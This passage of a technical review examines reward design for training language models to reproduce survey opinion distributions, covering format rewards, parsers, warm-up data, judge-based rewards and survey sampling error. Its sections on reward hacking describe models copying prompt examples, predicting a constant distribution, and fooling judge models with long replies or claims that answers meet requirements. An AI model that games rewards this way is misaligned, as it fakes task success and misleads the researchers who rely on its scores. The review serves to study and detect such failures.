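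Zhao and colleagues also tested the model on other tasks. It did better than imitation at recognising offensive language and similar content in most of the nine languages, and GPT-4o usually preferred its answers to open questions. But GPT-4o was given the same kind of national statements when making those comparisons, so its preference mostly confirms that the model learned to conform to them. The reward is also fairly noisy. GPT-4o-mini matched the researchers' hand labels on 81% of 101 responses, all for China.

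The researchers describe the trained model's answers as shorter and more decisive than the imitation model's. When asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral, the Iraqi version of the trained model says it would, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The imitation model acknowledges that the person might feel conflicted. Most Iraqis may well agree with the decisive answer, but the reward gives the model no reason ever to give the answers that other Iraqis would.

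## What do format rewards achieve, and what do they miss?

All the rewards described so far need a program that can find the answer in the model's output. An output with no readable answer can't be counted in the answer distribution, and dropping it can distort the frequencies of the remaining answers. Format rewards make such outputs rarer, but they can also change which answers the model gives.

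Suppose a model answers the prices question 1,000 times and matches the survey, with 100 As, 200 Bs, 400 Cs and 300 Ds. In a third of the D answers, it adds a remark to the answer field ("D, and it gets worse every month") that the parser can't handle. Dropping those 100 outputs leaves frequencies of (0.11, 0.22, 0.44, 0.22), so D's share falls by almost eight percentage points. If answers for every option failed to parse at the same rate, dropping them wouldn't change the frequencies.

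Training on the readable answers alone would lead the model to choose D 39% of the time, because 30% of the readable answers would then be D. Nobody would notice until someone used a better parser. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* computes the model's frequencies from readable answers alone. Its test metrics also leave out unreadable outputs, so its accuracy figures describe only readable answers.

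### Bonuses, penalties and gates

The methods in this literature treat badly formed output quite differently.

| Method | What the program checks | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Four tags that open and close the reasoning and the answer | +0.25 for each correct tag |
| Evi-DA | Two structured outputs, each all or nothing | +0.15 for each valid output |
| Negotiation forecasts (Pham and colleagues) | Output is readable, with every requested measure and the right number of reactions | Whole reward becomes zero if any check fails |
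| DVR | Tags, plus a readable option number | +0.1 for correct structure, −1.5 if no option is readable |
| Witness advantage | A readable answer | Unreadable output counts as an extra answer with a target share of zero |

A large penalty for bad formatting can also push the model away from an opinion. With DVR's values, if D answers fail the format check a third of the time, their average reward is 0.53 lower than that of an option that never fails. In the earlier DVR example, D's reward for being too rare was only +0.15. Training would make the stray remarks less likely, as intended, but it would also make D less likely while the remarks continued.

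Unreadable outputs also weaken the signal from the other rollouts. Suppose four of eight rollouts match the respondent, and the distribution term is zero for every readable answer. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 1.87. If one of the wrong answers becomes unreadable and scores −1.5, the difference between the right answers and the remaining wrong ones falls to 1.10.

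The gate that Pham and colleagues use for negotiation forecasts rewards a well-formed output only for the quality of its forecast. But if every rollout in a group fails the format check, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A gate therefore works best on a model that can already produce the required format.

### Evi-DA's checks and their source

Evi-DA's model writes its value labels and its distribution as JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. Pham and colleagues check each output against a schema, which specifies the fields and the values they can hold. The labels pass if the required fields are present and each option has eight labels, each of them "low", "medium" or "high". The distribution passes if it includes every option, has no negative shares and its shares add up to roughly 1.

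The format checks give no partial credit. A distribution with the right proportions but a total of 1.2 would lose 0.15, five times what the running example loses for its errors under the JSD term. Once all 16 rollouts in a group pass both checks, the format terms are equal and cancel out of the advantages.

The paper says that the checks follow *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025). Agarwal and colleagues wanted to convert manufacturing records into JSON for a heavily regulated industry. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with two rewards. The first is 1 if the output has its reasoning and answer inside the expected tags, and 0 otherwise. The second compares the model's JSON with a correct record. It is the average of the share of fields whose values match exactly and the ratio of the shorter record's length to the longer one's, or 0 if the JSON can't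 be parsed.

Evi-DA keeps the yes-or-no check but applies it to the JSON schema instead of the tags. The graded reward would be a poor fit for surveys. If the model wrote (0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15) for the prices question, it would get every share wrong but still earn 0.5 for a record of the right length. Writing 0.39 instead of 0.40 would also count as a complete miss for that option. A distance such as JSD is a much better way to score the shares.

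### What is a correct tag worth?

Berdoz and colleagues use the reward

0.25 × number of correct tags − 0.01 × tokens away from the desired reasoning length + 1 if the answer is correct.

The four tags together are worth as much as a correct answer, and so are 100 tokens of reasoning length.

| Output | Tags | Length | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 20 tokens off | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1 | 1.80 |
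| Correct, exact length, one tag missing | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Wrong, exact length | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 150 tokens off | 1.00 | −1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

A wrong answer with reasoning of the ideal length receives twice the reward of a correct answer with reasoning that is 150 tokens too long or too short. The length penalty has no limit, so when the reasoning is 300 tokens off, the penalty outweighs all other rewards combined.

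In GRPO, the influence of each reward term depends on how much it varies within a group of rollouts. The tag reward has no effect once the model always writes the tags. The correctness reward varies most when half of the rollouts are correct, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5. The length term varies just as much if the rollouts' distances from the desired length have a standard deviation of 50 tokens.

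When all eight rollouts give the same answer, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns differences of two or three tokens into full-sized advantages. A model that has settled on its answers would therefore spend much of its training learning to write reasoning of the right length.

Length could also affect the answers themselves. If arguments for No are typically 40 tokens further from the desired length than arguments for Yes, No typically gets 0.4 less reward for length. The paper doesn't test the weights separately, so it is unclear whether this happened.

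### The repeated closing tag

In one sample that Berdoz and colleagues published, a Llama model trained on a conservative American's answers outputs an argument that some inequality is necessary, the answer "A) Yes" and then dozens of closing answer tags. Nothing in the stated reward discourages this repetition. The format term counts four tags, the length term measures only the reasoning, and the correctness term depends only on the answer. GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it would reinforce the extra tags whenever they followed a correct answer.

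That is a plausible explanation, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. The model may not have learned during supervised training when to stop, or the generation settings may have let it continue. The paper's other sample outputs from trained models end after a single closing tag.

DVR's format check is stricter but would also miss this repetition, because it requires exactly one opening tag of each kind but only at least one closing tag of each kind. Checking that the output ends at the first closing answer tag would catch it. The repetition doesn't change the recorded answer, so it mainly wastes computation.

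### Parsers that repair the output

A parser needs to accept some variation in how the same answer is written, such as "A) Yes" and "A", which both appear in Berdoz and colleagues' samples.

DVR's parser reads the last answer field or, if there is none, takes the last number in the output that matches an option. This would work for "so I'd go with 3". But DVR limits outputs to 256 tokens, and an output cut off after "prices worry me a lot with 2 kids at home" could count as option 2, "not very worried". An output cut off partway through a discussion of the options in order would count as the last option mentioned.

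The fallback therefore keeps some answers that would be lost if the response were dropped, but it also records some that the model never gave. The model loses only the 0.1 format bonus when the parser uses the fallback. Reporting how often this happened, and how the results change without the fallback, would show whether it matters.

Scoring a written distribution can also involve guesswork when its shares don't sum to 1. If the shares are (0.12, 0.24, 0.48, 0.36), dividing by their total of 1.2 recovers the survey's distribution exactly, so rescaling seems sensible. If the model instead writes "A 10%, B 20%, C 40%" and leaves out D, rescaling gives (0.14, 0.29, 0.57, 0), with a total variation distance of 0.30 from the survey, while assigning the missing 30% to D gives a perfect match. Evi-DA's schema check would reject the second output, which avoids the guess.

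The supervised baseline in the DVR paper rescales the probabilities of the option numbers before computing its loss. The loss compares the options only with one another, so it doesn't teach the model to write an option number. At test time, the program supplies the opening answer tag, which makes a number much more likely to follow. The researchers also excluded 994 of the 169,125 training rows (0.59%) from this baseline because the option numbers 10 and 11 take more than one token.

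### Supervised warm-up

A format reward can only reinforce formatting that the model already produces some of the time, so researchers often train the model on well-formed examples first. Berdoz and colleagues say that teaching the format is one purpose of their supervised stage, which leaves less for the format reward to teach. The supervised stage and GRPO together produced a higher macro-F1 than GRPO alone in all nine cases, but the examples also taught arguments and answers, so the gain can't all be attributed to formatting.

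Agarwal and colleagues reverse the order, using GRPO first and then supervised training to refine the model's use of the schema. The choice of training examples matters too. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Llama models fine-tuned without the JSON data collected for the project got worse, and concludes that skill at following schemas hardly carries over to reasoning within them.

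For surveys, warm-up examples can also skew the model's answers. To build DVR's warm-up set, the researchers had the untrained model answer each of 60,000 training rows four times and kept the first output that matched the respondent's real answer, which produced 33,045 examples. Four tries are more likely to produce a match for a respondent with a common opinion than for one with an opinion the model rarely gives.

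In the running example, the untrained model answers A to D with probabilities (0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15), so it matches a C respondent at least once in four tries 99% of the time, but an A respondent only 19% of the time. The resulting warm-up set would have answer shares of (0.03, 0.11, 0.63, 0.23), compared with (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30) in the survey. The warm-up, which is meant partly to teach format, would thus also teach the model to overuse C. DVR's KL penalty, with a weight of 0.02, then holds the model near this starting point. The comparison between DVR and the accuracy reward is still fair because both started from the same checkpoint, but that checkpoint may have had too little variety in its answers. Sampling the kept examples so that their answers match the survey's shares would fix this.

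### Do strict formats make answers worse?

Constrained decoding guarantees the format without a reward. At each step, the program blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, this can't reduce the probability of the correct answer, provided the format allows that answer. This is because rescaling divides the answer's original probability by the allowed tokens' total probability at each step, which is never above 1.

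The formula is still useful for survey questions, even though they have no single correct answer. In the example where a third of the D answers contain a stray remark, the model chooses D with probability 0.30 and then continues validly two-thirds of the time, so it gives a valid D answer with probability 0.20. Blocking the remark brings D back to 0.20 / (2/3) = 0.30, while dropping the failed outputs leaves it at 0.22. The results differ because the failure comes after the choice. If the model refused to answer before naming any option, blocking the refusal and dropping it would give the same frequencies.

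In one experiment, six Qwen models joined the last letters of several names, and a second model extracted the answer from their reasoning. Constraining the extracted answer raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points without changing the reasoning.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking for structured output can nevertheless reduce accuracy. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions, requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Without constrained decoding, the average accuracy of the six open-weight models fell by 0.9 to 6.6 points. The request itself lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models instead gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

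These results are mostly consistent. Nguyen and colleagues' proof holds the reasoning fixed and constrains only the answer. Lee and colleagues found that models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell when models had to write structured output before they had finished reasoning, though models with spare capacity still performed well.

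The models from DVR and from Berdoz and colleagues should therefore lose little, because they reason in ordinary prose before giving a short answer. Evi-DA looks more likely to lose performance, because its second prompt asks for JSON only, with the distribution first and a brief rationale after it. Unless the model reasons before starting the JSON, it gives the numbers before any reasoning that could improve them. Putting the rationale first would be an easy change to test. None of these format studies used survey questions, so the size of the loss on such questions is unknown.

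### A valid distribution can still be wrong

A schema check tests whether the output is a distribution, but not whether it resembles the population's distribution. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) passes all of Evi-DA's checks, even though it would mean that nobody worries about prices at all.

Evi-DA's prompt also includes a sample distribution, (0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.45), to illustrate the format. A model that copied it for every four-option question would always receive the full format reward. On the prices question, this distribution puts 30% of the population on the wrong options, but its JSD from the survey is only 0.08, so the model would also receive 0.41 of the 0.45 available for accuracy.

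## How can a model earn the reward without representing the population?

A model that copies a sample distribution from its prompt is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward hackable if one policy can earn more of it than another while doing worse at the real goal. By this standard, almost every survey reward is hackable. For example, Evi-DA's reward can give the worse of two forecasts a higher score.

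A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a model is improving. Suppose a checking program accepts 60% of a model's outputs, and a tenth of the accepted outputs are hacks, so 54% of all outputs are right. If further training raises the acceptance rate to 70% but also raises the share of hacks to 30% of accepted outputs, only 49% of all outputs are right.

Reward hacking has at least three causes, which call for different remedies. One cause is that the scorer makes mistakes, which the model learns to exploit. For example, the model could exploit a parser that guesses at unreadable answers or a language model that acts as judge. No published experiment seems to have shown this with a reward computed directly from survey shares, since simple arithmetic leaves few mistakes to exploit.

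Sometimes the score is right, but the model earned it through a shortcut that works only on the training questions. There are signs of this with survey rewards, but no proof. Two of the Evi-DA models improved on in-domain questions but got worse on newer ones. A shortcut could explain this, but so could the weak reasoning that Pham, Qu and colleagues blame.

Sometimes a model that maximizes the reward perfectly would still misrepresent the population. The main example is mode collapse, which experiments have demonstrated with the survey-share reward in *ACE-Align* and with GRPO on pairs of rollouts. Better parsers and more training questions can't fix this, because the model is already doing what it is rewarded for.

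### A typical distribution for every question

The simplest strategy is to predict the same distribution for every question. In a hypothetical survey with three four-option questions, a model could always predict the average of the three answer distributions, (0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30). The reward is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (in base 2) between the predicted and actual distributions.

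| Question | Survey (A, B, C, D) | JSD | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about prices | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| Trust in the courts | 0.15, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.936 |
| Importance of friends | 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| Mean | | 0.038 | 0.962 |

The constant predictor puts a quarter of the population on the wrong options for the courts question and still earns a reward of 0.936. Perfect forecasts for all three questions would raise the mean reward by only 0.038.

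GRPO might not leave the model there, because it magnifies small differences in reward. But the model will probably learn a typical shape first, since that helps with every question, while knowledge of the courts helps with only a few. Someone who saw the reward level off at 0.96 might well conclude that training was complete.

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) replaced six countries' answer distributions on six World Values Survey items with the average across the countries. This removed every difference between the countries, yet the mean JSD from the real answers was only 0.022, which would earn a reward of 0.978. The median JSD of the language models they tested was more than ten times as large.

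Chae and colleagues propose measuring how far countries' answers diverge from their common average, as a percentage of the divergence in human answers. Prompts with detailed personas had the lowest JSD in six of eight comparisons but kept only 14% to 59% of the human divergence. The researchers drew the personas' attributes without regard to country, which may partly explain this flattening. Prompts that named only the country exaggerated the divergence to between 184% and 501% of the human level. The measure ignores direction, so two countries could swap places without changing it. These models had no survey training, so the results show that JSD can miss flattening, but not that a JSD reward causes it.

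The obvious test is to compare the trained model with a constant distribution calculated from the training questions. Where the data allow, the comparison should also include stronger baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) builds several baselines from half of its respondents, including each question's overall answer distribution and a table of answers by demographic group, and tests them on the other half. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), no language model's predictions of how many units people would buy were better than those of a baseline that ignored the experimental condition, although the models would have looked good if only averages had been compared.

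It is unknown whether reward training produces constant predictors. Supervised fitting comes fairly close to producing them across countries, since Cao and colleagues' model lost little accuracy when they gave it a random country. But a predictor that ignores demographics beat DVR on JSD by a wide margin, so a trained model can also do worse than this baseline.

### Copying a related question

Evi-DA shows the model ten similar questions with the country's answers. The World Values Survey asks about confidence in many institutions with the same four options, so when training hides the question about courts, the retrieved evidence may well include the one about police. Copying the police distribution would earn a good reward, but the same strategy would fail on a question about music, which has no closely related question to copy from.

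Ranking by text similarity favours near-duplicates of the hidden item, although Pham, Qu and colleagues exclude the item itself from the evidence and say that retrieval isn't meant to find near-duplicates. A tester could remove these and measure how much less accurate the forecasts become. Another easy check would be to average the retrieved distributions, which none of the paper's seven baselines does. Such a baseline could be hard to beat, because *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that recent language models didn't always beat programs that predict answers from the similarity of question texts.

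Giving the model false evidence is a sharper test. A changed forecast doesn't prove copying by itself, because a good forecaster also responds to evidence. So the tester could give the model a false answer distribution for "How worried are you about rising sea levels?" and ask it to forecast answers to the same question about rising prices. A model that copies from similarly worded questions would follow the false figures, while one that considers the content would mostly ignore them. A model trained with a survey reward might copy this way, but nobody has demonstrated it.

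### Recalling published tables

Polling organisations publish their results, and language models train on much of the internet. A model may therefore earn the reward by reproducing a published table it has memorised. It can also memorise the answer distribution during reward training if the same question comes up often enough.

Questions fielded after the model's training data ends remove the first problem. Evi-DA therefore includes 200 newer questions from surveys released in 2025. However, the names of the two Ministral models it tests date them to December 2025, so their training data could include some of those surveys. The trained models did worse on the newer questions than on the in-domain ones, but the topics also differ. A fair test would match old and new questions by topic and difficulty and leave out questions that pollsters repeat every year, because last year's results are a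 good guess at this year's.

### Following option order or wording

Many survey scales run in a familiar direction, so a model could learn that the third of four options usually gets the most answers. Reversing the options tests for this. The correct forecast for the prices question would become (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10), and a model that still wrote (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30) would assign 40% of the population to the wrong options. For ordered scales, a reversal is a fairer test than a random shuffle, which produces a questionnaire that no pollster would use.

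Paraphrasing a question tests whether the model's forecast depends on wording, as long as the meaning stays the same. Human respondents also react to order and wording, so a small change in the forecast may be correct. Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options and found that supervised fitting can leave a model sensitive to their order. Survey rewards could produce the same sensitivity, but direct evidence is lacking.

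### Relying on national stereotypes

If the prompt describes people only by country, a model can score well by learning one typical answer pattern per country, without learning how people within that country differ. *DVMap* (2026) reports that nearly half of the World Values Survey questions have an entropy above 1.0 in the United States (three equally common answers would give 1.10 in natural logarithms). It also found that religion, income or occupation predicted some values much better than country did.

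Researchers can test for this shortcut by asking the model for separate forecasts for groups within a country, such as religious and non-religious Turks, and checking whether the difference between the forecasts matches the survey's in direction and size. Evi-DA can accept demographic groups, but its published tests define groups only by country, so they can't reveal the shortcut. CultureRL's national statements build the stereotype into the reward itself.

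### When a language model gives the reward

Free-text replies can't be compared with survey shares, so researchers often use another language model to score them. Most of the clear evidence of reward hacking in simulations of people comes from this kind of reward.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of everyday conversations. In one version, another copy of the same base model compared each reply with what the person had really said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. The other version directly trained the model to assign a higher probability to the person's real reply. The researchers tried both versions with and without written reasoning.

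The likelihood version is ordinary supervised fine-tuning if the model doesn't reason before replying. If it does, the trainer rewards the model's thought with the log-probability of the real reply given that thought, and the same update makes the real reply more probable after the thought. This reward is the log score, a proper scoring rule, applied to free text.

| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
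|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the model assigned less and less probability to the real replies. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as the paper's mention of perplexity suggests, −3.56 corresponds to a per-token probability of about 3% and −10.2 to about 0.004%.

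This comparison favours the likelihood-trained models because it tests them on the quantity they were trained to improve. A model that always wrote one excellent reply would also do badly on it. The win rates are better evidence. Two people compared model replies with real ones in 100 conversations per model, without knowing which replies were real, and the judge-trained models won none. The gap between 47.25% and 49.75% is too small to mean much at that sample size.

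The models trained with a judge wrote very long replies, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and repeated recent lines word for word. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward for length, other tricks appeared. A much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was harder to fool but too expensive to use in training.

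A stronger judge would solve only part of the problem, because the criteria also contributed to it. A reply that says everything counts as complete, even if no person would talk that way. Gandhi and colleagues had also considered scoring intention and style, but even Claude's scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of these (0.34 and 0.35). The two criteria they kept had correlations above 0.5, measured on 50 examples.

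*OPD Before RL* (2026) found a cruder trick on science questions, where a judge scored answers against a list of requirements. In one training setup, 75.2% of the final responses contained phrases claiming that the answer was correct or met the requirements. When the researchers told the same judge not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a model that started from a different kind of warm-up fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so training with the same judge doesn't always produce this hack.

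Judge-based rewards can also help. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, such as role-play and predicting what a character believes. Plain GRPO raised the average score from 0.533 to 0.678. Their method, which also shows the model the judge's written criticism during training, reached 0.726. Some of the tasks have recorded answers, so a model can't score well on them by flattering the judge. For example, GRPO raised the score on questions about who knows what in a conversation from 0.78 to 0.94.

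The results are less clear for tasks about particular people. GRPO raised a judge-scored measure of social skill from 0.277 to 0.423, but it added only two points on choosing what a fictional character did and four on recognising a user's own reply. Both gains are within the noise for 100 test items. Sun and colleagues' method gained 13 and 18 points on the same two tasks. Plain GRPO also made the model worse at keeping secrets, which the single reward score didn't directly measure.

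None of these experiments matched survey shares. A question with fixed options doesn't need a judge, which seems a good reason to keep one out of the reward.

### Why accuracy can favour the worse model

A hack is easy to miss if the test has the same flaw as the reward. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) criticise accuracy on these grounds in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*. They analyse the version that checks whether the model's most probable answer matches the one answer a person gave.

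On the prices question, a model that matches the population perfectly and a model that always answers C both get 40% accuracy, because C is the top answer for both. Yet the first has a total variation distance of 0 and the second 0.60. If accuracy is measured on a single respondent who answered D, a model that always answers D beats the perfect model. Wang and colleagues treat this reversal as the worst case. Averaging over respondents removes it here, because D is right for only 30% of them and C for 40%.

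Other reversals remain after averaging. A model with shares of (0.10, 0.20, 0.34, 0.36) assigns only 6% of the population to the wrong options, but because its top answer is D, its accuracy is 30%, ten points lower than that of the model that always answers C.

The paper measures how much answers vary with a "subjectivity coefficient", the entropy of the answer distribution divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split, and the prices question scores 0.92. For questions with three or more options, Wang and colleagues prove that a model which always gives one answer must have a total variation distance of at least

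(s log K − log 2) / log(K − 1),

where s is the coefficient and K the number of options. For the prices question the bound is 0.53, and the best such model is at 0.60.

They also argue that training on one recorded answer per person pulls the model towards that answer. This is true if the model can tell all the training examples apart, because it can then memorise each one. But the usual training loss is the log score, and when many people share a prompt, the model minimises it by matching the distribution of their answers. Supervised training therefore goes wrong when the model memorises the training data, whereas an exact-match reward has the wrong optimum even without memorisation.

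The proposed remedy, SALT, replaces each person's answer with the pooled answers of similar people to the same question. It pools more people when the model's predictions are more spread out. In a test of SALT, 193 people answered 100 questions by dividing a set of balls among the options according to how likely they were to choose each. Training used only each person's top option, and the model had to predict the full distributions of people left out of training.

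| Qwen3-8B | KL | JSD | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.28 | 0.285 | 0.575 |
| PPO, reward based on the top option | 4.14 | 0.259 | 0.540 |
| DPO, top option preferred to the others | 6.88 | 0.269 | 0.550 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the top option | 1.29 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| SALT | 0.29 | 0.083 | 0.272 |

The paper's table shows that PPO improves slightly on the untrained model on every measure, although the paper says it doesn't. Still, training with the reward improved the model far less than supervised training on the same labels.

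The experiment doesn't quite test the theory, because the theory treats a recorded answer as a random draw, while the labels were each person's favourite option and so vary less than real answers would. Pooling everyone who answered a question, regardless of how similar they were, also beat ordinary supervised training by a lot. Much of SALT's advantage may therefore come from learning how people in general answer each question, which a predictor that ignores who is answering could also do.

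### What the remedies cost

Using several metrics takes almost no extra work, because a program can compute them all from the same outputs. It would have revealed a problem with DPO in the table above, where JSD improved while KL got 61% worse. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) pairs JSD with chi-square divergence, which divides each squared error by the option's share and so penalises errors on rare answers heavily. But several metrics can miss the same problem. In the tests by Chae and colleagues, JSD and Wasserstein distance usually both gave better scores to the prompts that flattened the differences between countries. A metric also stops being an independent check once it becomes part of the reward.

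Held-out surveys are the best protection against shortcuts, and the most expensive if they require new fieldwork. They should differ from the training survey in more than their questions. In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) tested models on 3,918 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, including three models that Suh and colleagues had fitted to survey data without rewards. On a scale where higher is better and an even split scores 0.701, the fitted Llama-3-70B scored 0.805, compared with 0.844 for the ordinary chat version. The other two fitted models also scored lower than their chat versions.

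An unfamiliar task could explain why survey-trained models did worse on real social media opinion in Mao and colleagues' test. Suh and colleagues had trained base models to predict option letters, but Mao and colleagues asked every model to reason and write a distribution as JSON. Their conclusion that survey training damages performance is therefore too strong. A held-out test meant to measure knowledge of a population needs to use the same format as training. Even then, a low score can't show whether the model used a shortcut or the new population differs from the old one.

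A KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit the reward but doesn't improve the reward itself. It also requires extra computation with the reference model and can work against matching the survey. The judge-trained models of Gandhi and colleagues had a weak penalty (0.001 in the main text, 0.01 in the appendix) and still learned to exploit the reward. With the likelihood objective, higher penalties made training collapse, and the researchers had to remove the penalty. They note that they didn't test this in a controlled way.

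Early stopping helps when the model improves at first and starts hacking later. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which isn't about surveys, the reward was still rising at step 1302 while accuracy fell, because the model collected points for good behaviour without getting more answers right. Only accuracy on held-out questions revealed this. Early stopping therefore needs one held-out set for choosing when to stop and another for the final test. It can't fix a reward whose optimum is wrong, because stopping sooner only makes the same error less extreme.

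*What Broke & Why* fixes this by awarding the behaviour points only when the answer is correct. A survey version could award the format and label bonuses only when the forecast beats a constant predictor. That would stop a model from earning reward from the bonuses alone, but, as with other gates, the bonuses would provide no training signal when every rollout fails.

Subgroup audits expose stereotypes and flattening, but they need many respondents. With 50 people in a group, a share of 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so small groups are the hardest to check, and their training targets are already the least reliable. An audit of 55 groups at the usual 5% significance threshold would wrongly flag two or three groups even if the model were perfect. Averaging over groups can also hide failures, as it did for the age groups in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior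 Simulation*.

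## How well does a survey stand in for a population's opinion?

A model that reproduces a survey's answer distribution exactly, without taking shortcuts, has matched what one sample of people said in response to one wording in one year. These answers may differ from the population's opinion, and a reward computed from the survey can't measure the difference.

### How much of the target is noise?

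If 40% of a population would answer C, the share in a random sample of n people has a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / n). That is about 7 percentage points with 50 respondents and 1.5 with 1,000. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true share, so a survey of 50 people could easily put it anywhere from 26% to 54%. DVR accepts groups of 50, so some of its targets may be this imprecise.

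The table gives the average error for the whole distribution on the prices question, in total variation distance.

| Respondents | Standard error of a 40% share | Sample to population | One half of the sample to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The last column shows the split-half comparison. Nobody knows the population's true shares, so researchers divide the respondents into two random halves and measure the distance between the halves' answer shares. Because both halves come from the same population, any distance between them is noise.

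Because of this sampling noise, even a model that matched the population perfectly would be about 0.02 away from a survey of 1,000 people. A model that scores 0.010 isn't meaningfully better than one that scores 0.015, since both are below 0.02. On questions used in training, a score below 0.02 suggests that the model has learned the random errors in the sample.

The split-half distance overstates the floor because each half has only half the respondents and both halves are noisy. It is about twice the floor for total variation and four times the floor for JSD, because JSD grows with the square of the error. *GEMCo* (2026), which compares synthetic counselling conversations with 124 real ones, addresses this by also drawing random samples of the same sizes as the two sets it compares. Survey researchers could also draw samples matched in size to the sets they compare.

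For correlations, noise sets a ceiling instead. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions in place of 1,271 people from an earlier Baltimore survey. They registered the predictions before 1,161 residents answered the same questions. When they ranked the questions by the difference between conservatives and liberals, the model's ranking correlated at only 0.08 with the residents'. But the rankings from two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35, because conservatives and liberals barely differed on most of these questions. The model's failure to rank questions by how much the answers varied is more serious, because its correlation with the residents' ranking was 0.31, compared with 0.92 between the human halves.

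### Who answered?

The standard error assumes that everyone selected for the sample takes part, which is far from true. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 people responded in June 2026, or 86% of the panelists sampled. The response rate was 3% when counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The stated margin of error of 1.8 points covers only sampling error.

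Suppose 40% of the people who respond to a survey choose C, but only 36% of those who don't respond would have chosen it. With a 3% response rate, the true share is 0.03 × 40 + 0.97 × 36, or about 36%. The survey is off by almost four points, and a larger sample with the same response rate would have the same error. A low response rate doesn't prove that this error exists, because the people who decline may hold the same opinions as those who respond.

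Survey weights correct part of the problem by counting some respondents more than others. Suppose graduates make up half of the respondents but 35% of the population, and 20% of graduates and 40% of everyone else are "very worried" about prices. Then 30% of respondents are very worried, but the weighted share is 33%. DVR's Pew targets are unweighted, and Pham, Qu and colleagues' formula for Evi-DA also counts every respondent equally, so either method could train a model to match the unweighted 30%. The difference hardly matters when comparing two training methods against the same target, but it matters if someone presents the result as American public opinion.

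Weights can correct only for the attributes they include, and they usually make the estimates less precise. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 3,750 would have.

Treating a country as a single group hides these problems. Pham, Qu and colleagues do this in their tests because the test data record nothing about respondents except their country. If a national sample has too few rural people, the target leans towards urban opinion, and readers can't detect this from the national figures alone.

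### What counted as an answer?

Researchers usually remove "don't know" answers and refusals before computing each answer's share. If 50% of people support a policy, 30% oppose it and 20% don't know, removing the last group raises support to 62.5%. A model trained on that target would predict a clear majority when only half support the policy. Removing these answers is reasonable if the target is meant to describe people who have an opinion, but then researchers should state that limit alongside the forecast.

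Merging answer options also loses information. Berdoz and colleagues did this when they reduced the ANES answers to Yes, Neutral and No. On the prices question, merging the two less worried options and the two more worried ones gives (0.30, 0.70). A model that answers A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time matches the merged distribution exactly, but its total variation distance from the original four-option distribution is 0.50.

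The answer options can also make an opinion appear or disappear. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o did favour some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a neutral option was added, it chose that option in every comparison between the 11 countries. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of using the original study's statistical method, so this isn't an exact replication, but the effect of the extra option is hard to dispute.

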